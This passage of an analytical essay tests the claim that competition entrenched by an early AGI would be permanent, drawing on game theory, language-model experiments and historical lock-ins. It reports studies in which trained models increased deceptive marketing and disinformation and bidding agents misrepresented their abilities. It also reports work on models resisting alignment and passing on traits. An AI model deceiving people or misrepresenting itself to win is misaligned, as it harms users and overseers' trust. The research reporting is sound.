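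In one simple model, 100 agents choose in each period between reciprocating and constant defection. Each picks whichever had the higher payoff in the last period, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by accident. When δ is 0.9, reciprocating does better once about 6% of agents do it, so a population of defectors switches to reciprocating if six of them make a mistake in the same period. That happens about once in 1,900 periods. A population of reciprocators would need 95 simultaneous mistakes to switch to defection, which is unlikely enough to ignore. In the long run this population cooperates nearly all the time, even if everybody started by defecting.

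At δ = 0.6, leaving either outcome takes the same number of mistakes. In the very long run, cooperation prevails above that value and competition prevails below it. The order in which they arose eventually stops mattering, which is awkward for a claim about permanence.

The wait may be very long, though. With 1,000 agents instead of 100, escape requires 59 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait rises from 1,900 periods to around 10²⁶. If each period lasted one second, the average wait would be hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

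*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) showed that a population can change much faster when it can do so through a series of smaller steps. If the same 1,000 agents are divided into ten groups of 100 that deal only with their own members, each group escapes separately, and all ten would typically have done so after about 5,500 periods. This is a better argument for decentralisation than most in Williams's paper, because small, partly separate communities can experiment with cooperation without waiting for everyone else.

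The long waits also depend on agents making their mistakes independently. Thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model, and a single update could change all of them at once. That would make it easier to switch from competition to cooperation, and just as easy to switch back.

### No strategy is safe

Tit-for-tat and constant defection are only two of many ways to play a repeated game. *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that, if the future matters enough, any population using a single pure strategy can be invaded by some mixture of other strategies. A pure strategy is a fixed rule with no element of chance.

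A population of tit-for-tat players can run into trouble when it includes a suspicious variant that defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat afterwards. An ordinary tit-for-tat player who meets this variant retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting for as long as they keep playing. A more forgiving player, who defects only after two defections in a row, ignores the first offence, and both players cooperate from then on. With δ at 0.9, the forgiving player gets 27 points from such a meeting and the ordinary player about 24. The forgiving strategy spreads because it does better against the suspicious variant and equally well against everybody else in the population.

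The theorem applies to competition too. A suspicious tit-for-tat player defects first and then copies its opponent, so among constant defectors it always defects. It looks the same as the others and earns the same payoff, so its numbers can rise by chance. Once such players make up more than about 7% of the population, a newcomer who opens with cooperation does better than a constant defector. A world in which everyone competes might therefore contain many undetected agents who would cooperate if someone else did so first.

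These openings can let defection replace cooperation as well as the reverse. García and Traulsen simulated a population of 20 with three strategies: tit-for-tat, constant defection and unconditional cooperation. When everyone is cooperating, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them and take over, until tit-for-tat players return. When García and Traulsen added every other strategy that responds only to a partner's last move, cooperation became somewhat less common. They warn that modellers who choose a few convenient strategies can get misleading results.

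The same warning applies to the thresholds of 50% and 6%, which come from a model with only two strategies. They show how a threshold can arise and move, but they aren't estimates for AI. The wider result still weakens both halves of the sequencing claim. If no fixed strategy is safe from invasion, then neither competition in an AGI-first world nor cooperation in a DCI-first world is guaranteed to last.

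### Agents that read each other's code

Reciprocity requires agents to meet again. Software agents might be able to cooperate even if they meet only once, because one program can examine another before deciding what to do. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

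If both developers submit that program, each gets 3. If one secretly substitutes a different program, the other's program defects, and the developer who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium, which it could not otherwise be in this game.

Requiring identical text makes the arrangement fragile, since an extra space would ruin it. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can each find the proof they need, given enough time to search, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This holds even if different people wrote the two programs in different ways. The program defects against an opponent that always defects, because no such proof exists.

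Suppose a share *x* of agents cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They earn 3 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, while constant defectors always earn 1. The cooperators' average advantage is 2*x*, which is positive for any share above zero. Cooperation therefore has no threshold to reach, and a tiny group could start its spread long after AGI had arrived.

This assumes that the agents never misread each other. If defectors fool them with probability *e*, there is again a threshold, *e* / (2 − 3*e*). This is the earlier formula for repeated games with *e* in place of 1 − δ, so a 10% chance of being fooled has the same effect as a 10% chance that a relationship ends after each round. Both give a threshold of 1/17. A 40% chance of being fooled raises the threshold to one half.

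So agents would need a good deal of transparency, though not perfect transparency. Nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to prove what it will do, which is why Assadi doubts that AGIs could reassure one another this way. An agent would also need evidence that the code it had inspected was the code running. And mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a lone cooperator with no one to recognise gains nothing. Still, the possibility of cooperating this way counts against the idea that AGI can only make cooperation harder. If more capable AI could also be made more legible, thresholds would fall.

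### What a defender can reply

A defender of the claim can accept all of this and still object that some of these escapes would take longer than the universe has existed. That objection is strong if escape depends on random mistakes in a large, well-mixed population, but weaker if agents can act deliberately. Six agents in a hundred who agree to change together don't have to wait for six accidents to coincide, and they can learn from the threshold how many they need. The defender therefore has to explain why no such group could form.

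One explanation is that cooperators might already have disappeared. In the replicator equation, *x* approaches zero without reaching it, so a large enough improvement in conditions can always revive cooperation, even late. But real populations consist of whole agents, so the last cooperator can disappear. If a million agents start with 20% reciprocators and δ stays at 0.6, the equation leaves less than one reciprocator after about 13 units of time. Raising δ after that would not revive cooperation, because a strategy that no one uses can't spread.

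Extinction is usually final in biology, but a cooperative program is easier to bring back because someone can keep a copy or write a new one. Tit-for-tat, for example, takes only a few lines of code. But the world could permanently lose either the freedom to run such programs or everyone who wants to run them. Both losses are more plausible if one power controls the computers.

Conditions might also get worse as AI spreads. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI agents often deal with each other anonymously. Suppose δ is 0.9 but an agent recognises an old partner only two-thirds of the time, and otherwise treats it as a stranger. The effective δ falls to 0.6, and the share of reciprocators needed rises from 6% to 50%. Many AI agents might thus be stuck in competition where people would have escaped it. Giving agents lasting identities would address this serious worry, and developers could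 do so after AGI as well as before.

The strongest reply in Williams's favour is that a dominant AGI could change the payoffs. In the repeated game with δ at 0.9, a defector who exploits a reciprocator averages 1.4 points a round. If a ruler taxed mutual cooperation until it yielded less than 1.4 points instead of 3, constant defection would win from every mixed starting point. A ruler could also forbid agents to read each other's code, cut the links between networks or strengthen the feedback that keeps *S* high. Every way out described here depends on a quantity a sufficiently powerful actor could control.

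But whether such an actor would want to reverse competition depends on its goals, as with any singleton, and the equations don't model those. A power that deliberately kept its subjects competing, as some empires have done to stop them from uniting, could make competition last as long as its own rule. The ruler's aims and grip on power would then explain why competition lasted, without any theorem about replicators, tipping points or urns.

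## Whether competitive behaviour passes from one AI model to the next

Developers replace their AI models every few months, so competitive behaviour can last only if new models inherit it from earlier ones or each model learns it anew from its circumstances. Developers can address inherited behaviour by changing how they train models, but if circumstances lead each model to compete, somebody has to change the incentives.

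Researchers have tested parts of this process on language models, mostly in simulated markets and simple games.

### Training models to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, voters or attention has harmful side effects. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each message, chose one and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

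The trained models usually won slightly more often. GPT-4o checked their messages for five kinds of harm, including false claims about products and populist rhetoric. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons (five for each of two models), even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The paper's headline percentages make the changes sound larger than they are. After training on the variant with comments, Llama won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version. The reported "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" was an increase from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's pitches. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, the same training reduced disinformation from 7.8% to 5.5%.

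Some of the harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and education instead of with biographies, false product claims and populism still rose by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

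So training models to compete can teach them some ways of winning at other people's expense. But these comparisons are with models that weren't fine-tuned, so some of the increase might come from fine-tuning in general rather than from training to win.

Selection can have similar side effects without any training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve arithmetic problems for money. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while the other charged them for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote and paid the same whether they were right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

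After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Nobody in the second market had rewarded mistakes, but agents that wrote less saved money and also got more sums wrong. In a control group, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so rewriting the prompts didn't by itself cause the fall.

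The agents didn't know they were in a market or could go bankrupt. This supports Hendrycks's argument that selection can spread bad conduct without any AI wanting it. Getting sums wrong isn't competitive behaviour. But Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and learned to misrepresent their abilities.

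In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. The underlying model never changed, so anyone with access to the prompts could have reversed this apparent lock-in and recovered the original performance by restoring the original prompt.

### What a successor inherits

A model trained on another model's output can sometimes pick up a trait from that model, even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats unusually often.

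The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same trained network. A trait might therefore pass this way between two versions of one company's model, but not to a rival's model or to a successor the company trained from scratch.

Even when teacher and student share a base model, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training from a teacher model that favoured wolves, students named them in 50.4% of answers when the add-on was medium-sized, but in only 1% when it was very small and 10.3% when it was very large. Removing the student's usual system prompt reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect disappeared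 when the researchers retrained the whole network instead.

Nief and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and bands in small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its fine-tuning for outsiders to repeat the analysis on those models. Still, an effect that stops when someone changes a system prompt is unlikely to make competitive behaviour permanent.

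Competitive behaviour is more likely to pass through ordinary training data. If a developer trains a new model on conversations in which an older one lied to win customers, the new model can learn to lie from them, even if the two don't share a base model and the data contains no hidden signal. But the developer can also read those conversations and leave them out.

Habits might also last because they resist retraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic": a fine-tuned model tends to return towards what it learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on vast amounts of text. In one experiment they fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Judging by the training error, imitating an earlier copy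 was easier in all 27 comparisons, but the difference ranged from substantial (0.227 against 0.323) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on a few unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples became less safe fastest, then levelled off. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

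Ji and colleagues explain this by the relative amounts of pretraining and alignment data. Under their assumptions, if the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new training disturbs the alignment roughly 1,000 times as fast as it disturbs what the model learned in pretraining.

This would worry anyone who relies on a final round of fine-tuning to make AI cooperative, since a competitor could easily undo it. But models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, and human writing is full of both generosity and fraud. The harmful habits in El and Zou's models also came from a short round of fine-tuning, so by the same reasoning they should be easy to remove. Researchers could test this by retraining those models on honest messages and counting how many examples it takes to remove the habits.

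### Conventions and committed minorities

A group can also keep a habit that its members aren't strongly attached to. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) paired agents at random, usually from a group of 24, and asked each to pick a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a group. Even so, when they had ten letters to choose from, whole groups settled on one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

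The researchers then let groups settle on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to convert the rest varied widely. In a group of 48 running on Llama 3, one agent (about 2%) was enough. With Llama 2, one of the letters was so entrenched that the added agents had to make up 67% of the group. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

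Much of the variation came from the models' leanings. Each model had a stronger letter, which its groups tended to settle on, and a weaker one that was easier to overturn. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any outside push, even when it had come first and everyone was using it. If that holds for more serious conduct, which behaviour comes first may matter less than what a model is inclined to do anyway.

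Choosing a letter differs from competing because every agent wants to match, and a mismatch hurts both partners equally. In competition, defectors exploit a lone cooperator, so the thresholds don't transfer directly. The method is also in doubt, since *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable" because the agents behave inconsistently.

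### Generosity across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a game in which agents had a reason to be selfish. In each round, one agent could give some of its money to another, which received twice the amount. No pair met twice, so an agent couldn't expect to be repaid directly, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation.

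Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and in some runs their generosity rose and then collapsed. Those running on GPT-4o became slightly more selfish. When agents could punish others by giving up some of their own resources, Claude's agents did better, though they hardly ever used the option. Gemini's agents used it in about one encounter in seven and ended up much poorer.

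Whether cooperation grew among Claude agents depended on how the first generation behaved. The first agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their money in the three runs where cooperation grew, and 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial cooperation below which a society is "doomed to mutual defection".

This is the pattern a stag hunt would produce, and it is the most encouraging result here for Williams. But it comes from only five runs, and even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs by chance one time in ten. No one tried to rescue the failed societies, so calling them "doomed" is a guess. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, which suggests some of the growth came from the model's own tendencies rather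 than from selection.

### Newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compared results for newer models with published results for older ones. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example of the two AI developers. Attitudes that scored well then spread by copying through populations of 12 agents until all 12 had the same attitude.

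When the three attitudes started out equally common, aggression would have won a third of the time by chance. With the simplest instructions, it won in 4% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, aggression's share of wins fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Cooperation therefore persisted or grew stronger between these generations. The experiment doesn't show whether the newer models inherited this from the older ones or whether similar training produced it again.

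Zúñiga Bolívar also started some populations with eight aggressive agents out of 12, so that luck alone would give aggression two wins in three:

| Model and instructions | Aggression wins from an equal start | Aggression wins from an aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple instructions | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after revising its strategies | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, simple instructions | 2% | 22% |
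| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game described as a real-world scenario | 24% | 65% |

Starting conditions mattered in every row, but an aggressive majority never did better than expected by chance. With simple instructions, Claude's more peaceful agents won 88% of the time when they started as a minority of four.

Aggressive strategies did better in two situations. The first was when a model criticised and rewrote its own strategies, which improved the aggressive ones most, as Claude's second row shows. More capable models might therefore be better at competing as well as at cooperating. The second was when each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite by mistake. Aggressive majorities then won between 52% and 77% of the time.

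These agents were instructed to be aggressive or cooperative, so the experiment measures how well each attitude does rather than how likely a model is to adopt it. It also can't test permanence, because its design prevents any new attitude from appearing once all 12 agents share one.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group games. A population of 512 simulated users then tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. When users played in larger groups, the population moved towards selfishness, which left everyone worse off.

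One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one point or put it into a common fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally among all players. Everyone ends up with 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributor gets back 0.5 of the point it put in when the group has four players, but only about 0.03 when it has 64. Players see how many others contributed but not who, so they can't single out free-riders.

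GPT-5.4 Mini took part in both studies. It wrote strategies that sustained cooperation between pairs, yet selfishness spread in a population that included it when groups were large and anonymous. This favours the explanation that newcomers learn to compete from their circumstances, so replacing a selfish model with a more cooperative one might not help for long. The behaviour could also change without retraining if designers made the groups smaller or let agents recognise one another.

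### People and models

People choose which AI models to build and what to ask of them, so entrenched human beliefs could keep competition going even if the models had no lasting habits. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe how beliefs might become entrenched. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them. The users take the model for an independent source and become more confident, and the model then learns from their increased confidence, so the same evidence is counted again and again.

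Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all estimating some unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *λ₁*, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *λ₂*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of something false if:

*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1*

With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth.

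Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, and it is if trust never changes. But their equations also imply that people can recover if trust falls, because they keep making observations of their own. If both trust weights are 0.11 for the first 100 steps and then drop to 0.09, the false certainty fades faster than the loop renews it, and after about 65 more steps it carries no more weight than the genuine evidence. The longer the loop has been running, the longer recovery takes. Lowering trust is difficult in practice because people who are certain of something see little reason to trust their source less.

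The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted the authority, which summarised their views back to them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near one extreme. The agents received no new facts, so the simulation couldn't show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

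Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 ChatGPT conversations from one year and measured the diversity of what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and can't say why the drops occurred.

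None of these beliefs was about competition. But if people and AI models kept assuring each other that rivals will never hold back, they would have a reason to race even if everyone preferred not to, like hunters in a stag hunt who all settle for hare. The same loop could equally entrench the expectation that others will cooperate.

### The same agents in opposite orders

A direct test of Williams's claim would use the same agents every time and change only the order in which they entered. Researchers could create two teams from one model and give them equal computing budgets. The competitive team would have a central planner and instructions to maximise its own score. The cooperative team would have no leader, and its members would share what they earned and learned. Each trial would then have five steps:

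1. One team enters alone and plays until its behaviour settles.
2. The other team enters, and newcomers can join either side.
3. The researchers replace the agents with new models trained partly on records of the earlier play.
4. They try to reverse the result by raising the reward for the losing kind of conduct, a little at a time, up to a limit they chose beforehand.
5. They remove the extra reward and see whether the change lasts.

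Half the trials would start with the competitive team and half with the cooperative one. Further trials would need a centralised team that cooperates and a leaderless team that competes, to separate the effect of central control from the effect of the agents' behaviour. A control group with random replacement, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would show how far behaviour drifts by itself.

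The possible results would separate the rival views:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The first team's conduct prevails, and no push within the limit reverses it | Williams's claim |
| The first team's conduct prevails, but a moderate push reverses it for good | Competition is costly to leave but not permanent |
| Competition prevails in both orders | Competition wins whichever system comes first |
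| Cooperation prevails in both orders | An AGI-first order needn't lead to competition |

The amount of extra reward used in step 4 would matter as much as whether it worked. If restoring cooperation took twice as much extra reward as destroying it, the difference would measure hysteresis. Williams's paper has no such measurement.

A test like this could refute permanence much more easily than confirm it. If 20 trials produced no lasting return to cooperation, the true chance of one could still be as high as 14% per trial, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials, all without a lasting return. The cost wouldn't be prohibitive, since one run of Vallinder and Hughes's game cost about $10 with the most expensive model they used.

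Several of the experiments described here include parts of this test, but none includes all of it. Zúñiga Bolívar varied the starting majority, but no team arrived late and nobody tried to reverse the outcome. Ashery and colleagues let a convention settle and then measured how hard it was to overturn, in both directions, but their agents had no conflict of interest. Vallinder and Hughes followed a real conflict of interest through ten generations but did not vary who came first.

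A defender of Williams could object that agents in a simulation can't seize power stations or shut down their rivals' computers, so they never cross the threshold he means. The researchers could partly answer this by letting the leading team spend its points on changing the rules, for example by taxing cooperation or keeping newcomers out. They could also give some leading teams the goal of protecting everyone, to see whether the leader's goal matters more than the order of arrival.

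## Whether entrenched rivalries have been undone in the past

Unlike simulated agents, real states, firms and organisms have fought over physical resources, sometimes for centuries. Williams proposes testing his claim with historical studies of whether early arrangements in economic institutions, systems of government and communication networks became irreversible. If entrenched competition has often ended, he needs to explain why it wouldn't end after an AGI-first transition.

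Four questions apply to every case: what was entrenched, how long it lasted, what ended it, and whether outsiders (anyone other than the rivals) pushed for it to end.

| Case | What was entrenched | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did outsiders push? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | One layout | About 130 years so far | Nothing yet | No |
| North American railways | Incompatible track widths | Several decades | Mergers and agreements | Little |
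| British coal wagons | Small, inefficient wagons | Until after the Second World War | Nationalisation | Yes |
| African slave trades | Distrust | Over a century after the trades | It may be fading | Unclear |
| German towns | Local hostility to Jews | Nearly 600 years | Trade and migration weakened it in some towns | Partly |
| France and Germany | Military rivalry | Three wars in 75 years | Defeat, occupation and a treaty | Yes |
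| United States and Soviet Union | Growing nuclear arsenals | About 40 years | Political change and treaties | No |
| Single cells | Separate reproduction | Over a billion years | Limits on competition within groups | No |

### Keyboards, tracks and coal wagons

Much of the economic debate about lock-in began with the typewriter. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the new layout. Better mechanisms soon made the layout unnecessary, and a rival keyboard placed in a single row ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

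David gives three causes:

- A typist's training and an employer's machine had to match.
- Every additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and every additional machine made the skill more valuable.
- Typists were expensive to retrain, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY.

Nobody had to enforce the standard. David says "decentralized decision making" was enough to hold it in place. This is a problem for Williams, who cites the paper as evidence that centralised systems are hard to leave, because a market with no central controller got stuck just as firmly.

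Economists disagree about whether QWERTY, the keyboard typists got stuck with, is a bad one. David relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard soon paid for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that they showed the experiments were dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at only 2–6%. He also reports ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate of about 10%, but accepts that switching would probably cost more than it gained.

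Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Dvorak conducted the Navy's 1944 study, and that a 1956 government trial with 20 typists found no case for switching. They also defend QWERTY's original design. In a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words, letters on neighbouring bars would follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Anyone can now rearrange a computer's keys with software, but few people do, so they conclude that QWERTY's survival doesn't depend on its history. This conclusion is weak because typists would still have to retrain, which was the expensive part in David's account.

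Williams asks whether people can leave an entrenched arrangement, whatever its quality. QWERTY has lasted, but if replacing it would bring a gain of at most 10%, nobody has had much reason to try. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence about whether a lock-in could last when people have a strong reason to leave.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models the general process. There are two technologies, A and B, and each improves as more people adopt it. Half of the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In Puffert's example, each technology starts out worth 10 points to newcomers who prefer it and 8 points to the rest, and it gains a point for every ten people who adopt it. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even newcomers who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

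If a coin toss decided which side each newcomer naturally preferred, one side would get that far ahead after about 440 adopters on average. Just after that point, a subsidy of little more than 0.1 points would win back newcomers who naturally prefer B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8 points. So Arthur's model supports the claim that competition could get harder to leave, but a large enough subsidy still works. A later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), describes the locked-in path as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies", a much weaker claim than Williams's.

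Arthur also imagines an island where new drivers can choose either side of the road. Once everybody kept to one side, small payments to individuals wouldn't get anyone to switch, but a government can order everyone to switch together. Sweden did so in September 1967, moving from the left to the right overnight.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, using the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats:

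- In the first degree, history decides the outcome but does no harm. If the formats were equally good, it wouldn't matter which one won.
- In the second degree, people make a reasonable choice and regret it later. Buyers might have chosen VHS before anyone could know that Betamax would turn out better.
- In the third degree, people end up with the worse option even though they could have known about a better one and reached it at a worthwhile cost.

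Liebowitz and Margolis argue that Betamax wasn't better than VHS, and that markets rarely stay stuck with a worse technology when the mistake is avoidable, because somebody can usually profit by correcting it. For example, the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost at first and recover the money once it had caught on.

This is a good argument about video recorders, but it is less reassuring about AI. Nobody owns cooperation, so a developer that paid to bring it about would share the benefits with rivals that paid nothing. A dominant AGI could also forbid cooperation. And people could be stuck permanently in a competitive order that Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't call inefficient, if the burden of leaving it always outweighed the benefits.

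Railways are a better test than keyboards because incompatible tracks were costly. Puffert reports that North America had six widely used gauges (distances between the rails) by the 1870s. As long-distance traffic grew, companies merged or agreed on a common gauge. In 1886 the railways of the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over two days. They solved the same problem that the hare hunters face, which is that they can return to hunting stag only if enough of them switch together.

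Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives politics more of the credit for standardising railway gauges, saying that the Gauge Act of 1846 settled the conflict in Britain and the Union's victory in the Civil War made one gauge the American standard. The dates in Puffert's review suggest that neither event fully standardised the gauges, since Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own until 1892 and North America still had six in the decade after the war.

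Some countries waited too long to adopt a common railway gauge. Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges, and Spain has kept its own because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Where railways did agree on a gauge, they always chose one of the earliest. Early events therefore had a lasting influence on which gauge was adopted, but they didn't make the conflict between gauges permanent.

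Britain kept using small coal wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert cites Peter Scott's finding that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But mines owned many of the old wagons, the law protected their owners, and a railway would have gained little from larger wagons until most of the old ones had gone. The problem ended after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways. In this case a central authority broke a lock-in that scattered owners had sustained, whereas Williams's pairing of centralisation with lock-in would suggest the opposite.

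Whether nationalisation was an outside push depends on the definition, because the government was outside the coal market but inside the country. Williams includes regulation among the outside conditions in his model, so a new law is an outside push by his definition.

### Distrust that outlives its cause

A government can't order people to trust each other the way it can order drivers to change sides of the road. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) tested whether the slave trades still affect trust a century after they ended. Raiders and armies took most of the early captives. Later, people also kidnapped or tricked their neighbours and relatives into slavery, often in exchange for guns. Almost 20% of the 144 former slaves a missionary interviewed in Sierra Leone in the 1840s had been sold by relatives or friends.

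Nunn and Wantchekon combined shipping records with a 2005 survey of about 21,700 people in 17 African countries. Members of the ethnic groups that had lost the most people to the slave trades trusted their relatives, neighbours and local councils least. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in a group's losses was associated with a fall of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations in trust. This effect is modest, and the slave trades account for only about 1% of the variation in how much individuals trust their neighbours.

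To check whether the slave trade had caused the distrust, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast, since ships took more people from groups that lived near it. Africans from further inland are more trusting, but in Europe and Asia trust has no clear relationship with distance from the sea. The researchers also separated the effect of the history of a person's ethnic group from the effect of the history of the place where that person now lives. The group's history mattered at least twice as much, so people seem to carry much of the distrust with them as a belief or habit.

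The effects of competitive behaviour in this case outlasted the original incentive, which supports part of Williams's argument. But the case doesn't show that the effects are permanent. Distrust may sustain itself by weakening institutions, which then give people further reason for distrust, or it may be fading slowly. Nunn and Wantchekon cite a study which found that East and West Germans held different views about the role of government after 45 years of division. The study predicted that the difference would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. If the time needed is proportional to the length of the original shock, the effects of 400 years of slave trading would take roughly 180 to 360 years to disappear, so a survey after one century would still detect them.

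Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found a much longer-lasting pattern in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in those towns as in towns where Jews had lived without such a massacre. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was about one and a half times as high in those towns. But attacks in the 1920s were rare everywhere, so the sixfold difference depends on a small number of towns.

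Voigtländer and Voth found that the hostility had little or no continuity in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League or in cities that grew quickly through migration. Newcomers and commercial contacts seem to have weakened the local tradition. That is closer to gradual outside influence than to the single large push Williams has in mind.

Studies like these face a serious statistical objection. Places close together tend to be alike, so high values of one characteristic will often coincide with high values of an unrelated one by chance. A researcher who counts 100 neighbouring towns as 100 separate pieces of evidence may mistake such a coincidence for a strong effect. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 studies of this type and found that random patterns that varied smoothly across the map often explained the modern data better than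 the real historical variable did.

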